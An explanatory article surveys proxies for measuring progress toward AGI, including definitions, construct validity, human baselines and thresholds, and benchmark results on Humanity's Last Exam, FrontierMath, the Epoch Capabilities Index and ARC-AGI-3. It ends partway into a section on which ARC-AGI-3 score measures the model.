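# Proxy metrics for AGI: expert benchmarks, job parity and the automation of AI research

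## What a proxy for AGI is and how to judge one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive work. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers, companies and forecasters estimate how near it is using proxies, which are things they can measure, such as an exam score or the share of a job that an AI can do. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an association of researchers in the field, lists more than a dozen proposed tests and frameworks. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. None is generally accepted. When Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither named a definition or a test.

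### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could destabilise a confrontation between equally strong powers. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the full wording in its briefing *AGI*.

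The term spread through a separate coinage by Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, who did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel accepted it with some reservations, among them that no real-world intelligence is ever totally general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as 2002 or so.

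The meaning of AGI has drifted since. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser describes how generality has become conflated with superhuman ability, although the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google already counts those first models as AGI.

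### Three families of definition

Most current definitions of AGI are economic, cognitive or learning-based. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) groups prominent definitions this way according to whether they require a system to do tasks or to learn them, and how wide a range of tasks they count.

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can check this literally, because that would require listing all economically valuable work, deciding whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and comparing people with machines on every item. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition unassessable because the list of tasks keeps growing. In practice, testers take a sample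 of work and treat the result as evidence about the rest. The company now relies on the term less, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report on the principles that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman published this year.

Cognitive definitions describe AGI by its mental abilities rather than its economic effects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning one such adult rather than the pooled knowledge of all educated people. These definitions also need a proxy, because abilities such as reasoning and memory can be observed only through performance on tasks, and somebody has to choose the tasks.

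Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by skill itself. The measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is by far the more efficient learner. Chollet formalizes the definition using algorithmic information theory, whose central quantity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No procedure can compute that length in general, so this family also needs a proxy. Chollet's was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require little knowledge beyond what humans have almost from birth.

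The same system can count as AGI under one of these families and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families tested, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and learning definitions did not, and the economic one was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. Better capability data alone will not end the argument, because the families measure different quantities.

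Goldfeder and colleagues raise the more basic objection that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. The dispute matters less for measurement than for whether "general" is the right word, since we can still ask whether an AI matches humans even if humans are specialists.

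### The proxies in use

The most discussed proxies for AGI are expert-level benchmark performance, job parity and the automation of AI research. Benchmark performance is the easiest to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can rerun it on the next system and compare the results.

Job parity means that an AI does a person's job at least as well as that person does. It is the proxy closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the idea is older. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a human-level AI should be able to do the tasks people get paid for.

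AI research is a single, small occupation, but automating it is of interest because progress in it feeds back into AI. METR lists this automation as something that could speed up progress towards AGI, and OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both class a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk.

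Four questions help in judging any proxy for AGI: whether it measures what it claims to, which humans the AI is compared with, where the threshold is set, and whether the result describes what an AI can do or what people use it for.

### Construct validity

A test score shows how well a system answered particular questions, but people usually want to conclude something broader from it, such as that the system reasons well about mathematics. Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and so how well it supports the broader conclusion. A ruler measures height directly, but an ability is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that testers can only infer from indicators.

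*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A score can mislead if the task doesn't fully test the phenomenon or if the metric misjudges the answers. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers. A strict answer format can instead understate a system's ability by marking a correct solution wrong because of its layout.

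One way to check validity is to look at how scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classical criteria. Two tests of mathematics should correlate strongly with each other across systems (convergent validity) and less strongly with a test of something else, such as history trivia (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally well with every other, the scores support a claim about general benchmark performance but not about mathematics in particular. This makes AGI hard to test for, because a factor common to all benchmarks might be general intelligence or only skill at benchmarks, and we cannot tell which from the correlations.

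Benchmark developers often don't check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which is called construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

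### Choosing the human baseline

The human baseline is the group of people whose results are compared with an AI's. The choice of group can determine whether the AI counts as human-level. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test where the median score is 50 for average adults and 80 for people who practise the relevant profession. The system has passed human level if the baseline is average adults, but not if it is practitioners, so two newspapers could correctly report opposite conclusions from the same result.

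It helps to distinguish three human reference points. The median adult is the natural comparison for a definition of AGI based on cognitive ability. The median worker in an occupation matters to an employer deciding whether an AI could do the job. The top expert matters for work at the frontier of a field, where typical competence produces nothing new.

Even "the median adult" can be defined in different ways. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a baseline covering all ages and health conditions includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier for an AI to reach. How a group compares with the average can also depend on the ability measured. Students who take the international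 PISA school tests, for example, may be above the world average in awareness of their own thinking and below it in everyday knowledge.

Expert baselines vary just as much, which is why the STREAM standard requires developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited and what their expertise was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that small samples give noisy estimates. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing and interpreting AI experiments, uses a strict baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, gave each task to at least two of them, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. This bar is higher than it may look, because if two experts work independently, the chance that at least one of them beats the median expert is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

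A human baseline also depends on the conditions people worked under. In *TasteVal*, the experts had the same computing budget, time and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. Few benchmarks document this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text and found a human baseline in 49. Only one report stated a time limit for its human participants. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether the people were hurried, badly paid or working without tools that the AI had.

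### Where the threshold lies

A baseline gives a scale, but judging whether a system is AGI also requires a threshold. An operational definition of AGI sets one in advance by specifying the test and the score that counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and distinguish a system above the human median in all ten from one at the 99th percentile in all ten. The second claim is much stronger, even though both use the same tests and compare the system with the same people. DeepMind's older Levels of AGI framework uses a series of increasing thresholds instead of a single one.

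Whether a threshold applies to the average score or to every area can matter more than how high it is. AI systems tend to be far above human level in some areas and below it in others. A system that scores 100 in nine areas and 10 in the tenth has an average of 91, so it passes a threshold of 90 on the average but fails one that requires at least 50 in every area.

Aguilera Briones also asks who sets the threshold. A threshold set by a company that profits from a particular verdict is less fit to serve as a public standard, though the company's interest doesn't by itself make the threshold wrong.

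### Ability and use

Some proxies measure what an AI can do in tests, and others measure what people use it for. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. According to METR, the effect on jobs depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as capability. Use can therefore lag ability by years, or get ahead of it, as when a firm replaces staff with a system that turns out to be unable to do the work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by ability, so a system could meet the definition before any employer had bought it. Burnell and colleagues recommend both kinds of evidence, because cognitive tests help explain why a system fails, while tests in real workflows are better at predicting economic effects.

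### Necessary and sufficient signs

A sign of AGI is necessary if every AGI would show it, and sufficient if only an AGI could show it. A system that lacks a necessary sign is therefore not an AGI, while one that shows a sufficient sign is. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. On their view, matching people in each faculty is a necessary sign of AGI, but matching them in just one is not sufficient.

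Chollet explains why people so readily mistake a necessary sign of general intelligence, or no sign at all, for a sufficient one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it, and could have used that intelligence to learn much else. A chess program gets its skill from its programmers' work or from enormous amounts of training, so its skill does not imply general intelligence. How strongly a pass on any test indicates general intelligence depends on how often systems without it would also pass. People without general intelligence almost never play strong chess, but machines without it routinely do. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs Chollet's own series of tests, likewise warns that even saturation of the latest version, with scores so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems, would not prove AGI.

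Whether a proxy is necessary or sufficient for AGI also depends on the definition of AGI. A top score on an expert exam is not necessary under the cognitive definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because most well-educated adults would fail the exam. Parity in one occupation establishes little about the others. Parity across most economically valuable work would be sufficient under OpenAI's charter, but only because it restates the charter's definition, so it is just as hard to measure. Automated AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient under the cognitive definition, since few educated adults can do such research and a system might do it well while handling social situations badly. It is useful as an early warning because, if it speeds up AI progress generally, AGI under any of these definitions could come sooner.

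## Expert exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Language models tend to reach the top of an expert exam within a few years, so exam developers keep having to write harder ones. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), published in 2021, consists of multiple-choice questions on a broad range of academic subjects. The MMLU paper estimated that experts would score about 90%, and leading models had passed that level by January 2025. GPQA, from late 2023, contains graduate-level science questions that people cannot answer just by searching the web. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected human results on GPQA Diamond, the most widely reported subset. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 81% in one study and 70% in another, while PhD-level people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Greg Burnham,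 who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, said on one of its podcasts that GPQA became saturated in the winter of 2025.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. The preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), presents it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), drops the word "final".

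Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, but 41% are in mathematics. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed in a medieval tradition of Hebrew pronunciation. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted.

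Contributors first had to try each question on the leading models of the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and narrowed down. The reviewers did not have to check the contributor's full solution. Another model, o3-mini, grades systems by comparing their final answers with the answer key.

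When the exam launched, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. These scores were low partly because the screening had removed the questions that such models could answer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25.3%, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that the top leaderboard score was about 38% in February 2026. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0%. It used tools, which the models tested at launch did not have, so its score overstates how much the models themselves improved.

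HLE has no established human baseline. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, gives an average above 90% for human experts, but the HLE paper reports no test of people to support this. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' own estimate, from an audit, that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. Since nobody is an expert in all of HLE's hundred or so subjects, a baseline would have to combine the results of many specialists, each answering questions in their own field.

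### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. All but 12 of the problems are private.

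On FrontierMath, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula. A computer then checks the answer. Nobody reads the reasoning, so a model could in principle get credit for a lucky guess or an unjustified shortcut. To limit this, Epoch AI has reviewers check that guessing and pattern matching will generally fail.

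The nearest thing to a human baseline comes from teams of mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, about 40 people, who had four and a half hours and internet access. Together, the teams solved 35% of the problems they were given. A single problem can take a specialist most of that time, so the result is well below what good mathematicians could do in a month.

No model scored above 2% on FrontierMath when it came out in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). On Tier 4, the best score in July 2025 was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% that October, a lead of one problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Claude Fable 5 reached roughly 88% in June 2026, and OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for that model in September. Epoch AI corrected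 the problems in June 2026, so the last two scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public. The other 41 are used for testing, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. Fable 5.1's score in the same launch post changed from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34), according to the news site TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Differences of this size between models are weak evidence that one is better.

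### Why one model scores 98% and 57%

Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but scored only 57.2% on HLE, even with tools. OpenAI's launch post gives these scores for Astra and three other models:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 83.0% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 87.8% | 65.0% |
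| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 63.6% |

Errors in the answer key explain part of the gap. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the mark, so even a perfect system would score below 100%. HLE's screening, which removes questions that models answer correctly, also raises the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the screening models can answer 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, 950 have correct keys, and 190 of those pass the screening. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys also pass, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Questions with wrong keys then make up about 21% of the pool.

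In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, in some cases because experts disagreed or the team lacked the expertise. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but the team used models to flag suspect questions and suggest repairs, so some corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

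The HLE organisers' lower estimate of 15.4% comes from a second audit, in which students from leading American universities worked through 200 sampled questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors then discussed each flagged error until they agreed. The review procedure affects the result. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% with several reviewers, but 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

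FrontierMath had errors too. An early second review of a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, but the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Astra's score of 97.6% was on the corrected test and would have been very unlikely on the original.

Still, a correction of 7 to 10 points cannot close a 40-point gap. Errors also cannot explain why Fable 5.1 beats Astra on HLE but trails it on FrontierMath, since both models were graded with the same answer keys. Much of the difference must come from what the exams cover. A FrontierMath answer follows from definitions and known theorems, so a model can work towards it by reasoning and computing. HLE includes facts that a model cannot deduce, such as the anatomy of a hummingbird's tail, historical details, local customs and findings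 from contributors' own experiments that may be hard to find in the literature.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on different exams are hard to compare because the exams differ in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, using a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve connects them:

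expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from low to high over a narrower range of capability. The method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

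The curve also shows why a saturated test is of little use. With a slope of 1, models four and five units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2% and 99.3%, and errors in the answer key can easily hide a difference of about one point. Near the middle of the curve, the same one-unit increase in capability raises the score by more than 20 points.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Astra an ECI of 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The overall ranking depends on which benchmarks go into the index. In Epoch AI's single-subject versions, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Astra also trails Fable 5.1, 61.2 to 65.7, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks.

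### Placing human experts on the scale

An ECI of 166 does not show how a model compares with people. To estimate this, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people into the same calculation as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. On technical and scientific benchmarks, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53, in the units of the original method rather than the ECI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the domain experts, while GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

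These positions rest on very few measurements. Most of the human groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, incentives and access to tools. The top performers are a leading player of the geography test GeoBench and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who took a competition mathematics test.

Jaggedness, the uneven pattern of AI abilities, is a more basic problem. The method assumes that one underlying capability explains all the scores. That works fairly well for people, since someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question. AI models often do the first and fail the second. To get a sensible ranking, the lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that people find easy. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Researchers had tested average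 people mainly on common-sense tasks, which the method counts as hard because models did badly on them, and had tested experts mainly on science. The lab thinks missing data caused part of this, since adding estimated scores put most expert groups back above the average human.

"Expert level" on this scale means matching experts' accuracy on well-defined technical questions. A reader of the lab's post objected that average humans and experts are both still employable, and the lab replied that its tiers did not imply models could replace them.

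### Unsolved problems

Unlike exam questions, unsolved problems have no known answers, so there is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Open Problems in January 2026. Working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judges whether a solution would be at least moderately interesting. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem qualifies only if a computer can check a proposed solution, which leaves out many important questions.

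Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Models must submit a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

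Because they require proofs in Lean, these results underestimate what models can discover. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

Human judges can assess ordinary written proofs, but this takes far more work. In the second round of a project called First Proof, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

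The most striking results were not part of any benchmark. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It also improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a result on unusually large gaps between primes. It is hard to calculate a success rate from results like these, because companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried or what they spent. On the Erdős benchmark, where the success rate can be measured, it is low.

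### What superhuman mathematics implies about generality

AI can now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, which makes it superhuman in at least part of mathematics. This is better evidence of generality than a chess program's victories, because Astra is a general-purpose model that also writes code, drafts documents and operates software. Research mathematics is also much more varied than chess, and a model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem.

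But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Computers can check many of the answers automatically, so developers can train a model on vast numbers of problems and reward it for each correct answer. Few other kinds of work offer such clear feedback. Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the ordinary office skill of operating a computer. It would be very odd for a person who can do research-level mathematics to have trouble with routine software.

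Burnham suggests testing for generality more directly by keeping two unrelated benchmarks secret, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise together. If they do, models may be gaining some general ability. But Burnham concedes that a developer might happen to have trained its model on material resembling one of the hidden tests.

### Contamination and training towards the test

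If a model saw the questions and answers during training, its score may reflect memory. HLE's public questions have been available since January 2025, so every newer model could have trained on them. The organisers keep a private set for comparison, since a model that does much better on the public questions has probably memorised some of them. FrontierMath relies on keeping nearly all of its problems private, but OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) objects that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. It argues that such deals undermine the conditions for trustworthy testing.

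The criticism of the arrangement is fair, but access does not explain the overall rise in scores. Anthropic has no such access, and its Fable 5.1 still solved more than three-quarters of Tier 4 by every published figure. Access to solutions is even less of a concern with the Erdős problems, because nobody knew a solution to any of them in August 2026. The concern will grow as solutions enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training ended.

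Developers can also raise a score without seeing the test, by training on similar material. Keeping the questions private offers little protection against this, because developers can imitate the style of the public examples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted models' scores drastically. The models tested are now old, but making such changes is still a good way to check whether a skill extends beyond the familiar format. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for a different practice, rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that settings are often still changing in the hours before a launch. Chen proposes that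 companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### What an expert score supports

Burnham argues that a benchmark score is evidence of how well a model does on tasks like those in the benchmark. Barring outright cheating, a model that does well on GPQA will also answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but GPQA could not show how much this helps a working scientist. Tom Adamczewski, a colleague at Epoch AI, is more troubled by the gap between scores and practical effects. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA to change the economy far more than it did, and suspects that some part of real work is inherently hard to test.

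Branford and Kraft call many benchmarks "largely useless". Their main evidence is a review by Bean and colleagues, which covers only the period up to the end of 2024, before HLE appeared. A test published without evidence of construct validity may also still be valid. FrontierMath now has a little of this evidence, because Astra, which leads on Tier 4, was also the only model to solve any of the Erdős problems in the benchmark run. Mathematicians' growing use of AI is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

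HLE has no comparable link to work outside the exam. Its organisers write that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. A researcher also has to choose a worthwhile question, notice when an approach is failing and judge a result without a known answer to check it against. Burnham advises anyone who wants a test that models have not already mastered to give up at least one feature of the classic exam: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or the requirement that human experts still do better.

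## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Unlike expert exams, the ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. The puzzles, from Chollet's ARC Prize organisation, were hard for AI when they came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored less than one percentage point short of perfect on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize, which had run the test, declined to call the model AGI.

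### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

A test of how efficiently a system learns needs tasks that nobody can prepare for. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

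ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. Models that answered straight away did badly, however much text they had trained on. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that take people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

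Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither colours nor ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times over. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any company had overfitted to the tests on purpose, or how much overfitting had helped.

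### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 simple video games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, and how to submit a move. In one game, players have to discover that they can rotate a bucket and dip it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

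The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize's official scores for commercial models come from 55 others that it does not publish.

To check that people could solve the games, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game, with a single attempt each and no prior exposure to it. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases its statement that humans score 100% on this rule, so the figure does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. The results for the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones, are listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance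 on ARC-AGI-3* and add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

A player's score depends on how many moves it needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves, h, among the people who completed it, and compares it with the number the AI took, a:

level score = (h / a)²

The score for each level is the median person's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared. If the median person needed 10 moves, an AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so blind trial and error earns almost no credit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also caps the credit for beating the human baseline on any one level and gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, so an AI that completes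 only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%, on that game. The final score is the average over all games.

The baseline is higher than the average adult's performance because each level's median excludes people who gave up on that level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The best players would beat the baseline comfortably. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median because one lucky choice could decide a level. This change and a looser cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

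### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games to find out why the next models did no better. The most common failure was noticing what a move did but not how that could help win the game. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed one level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea in the next level and never recovered.

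Scores then rose quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's official results with standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the last three models. The harness is the software around the model.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
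| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Astra also needed fewer moves than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model beat the median human on 96% of levels, using about half as many moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

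The comparison counts only moves. Astra had no limit on thinking time between moves, and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The result therefore shows that Astra needs less experience than people to learn these games, but not that it learns them more cheaply.

### Which score measures the model

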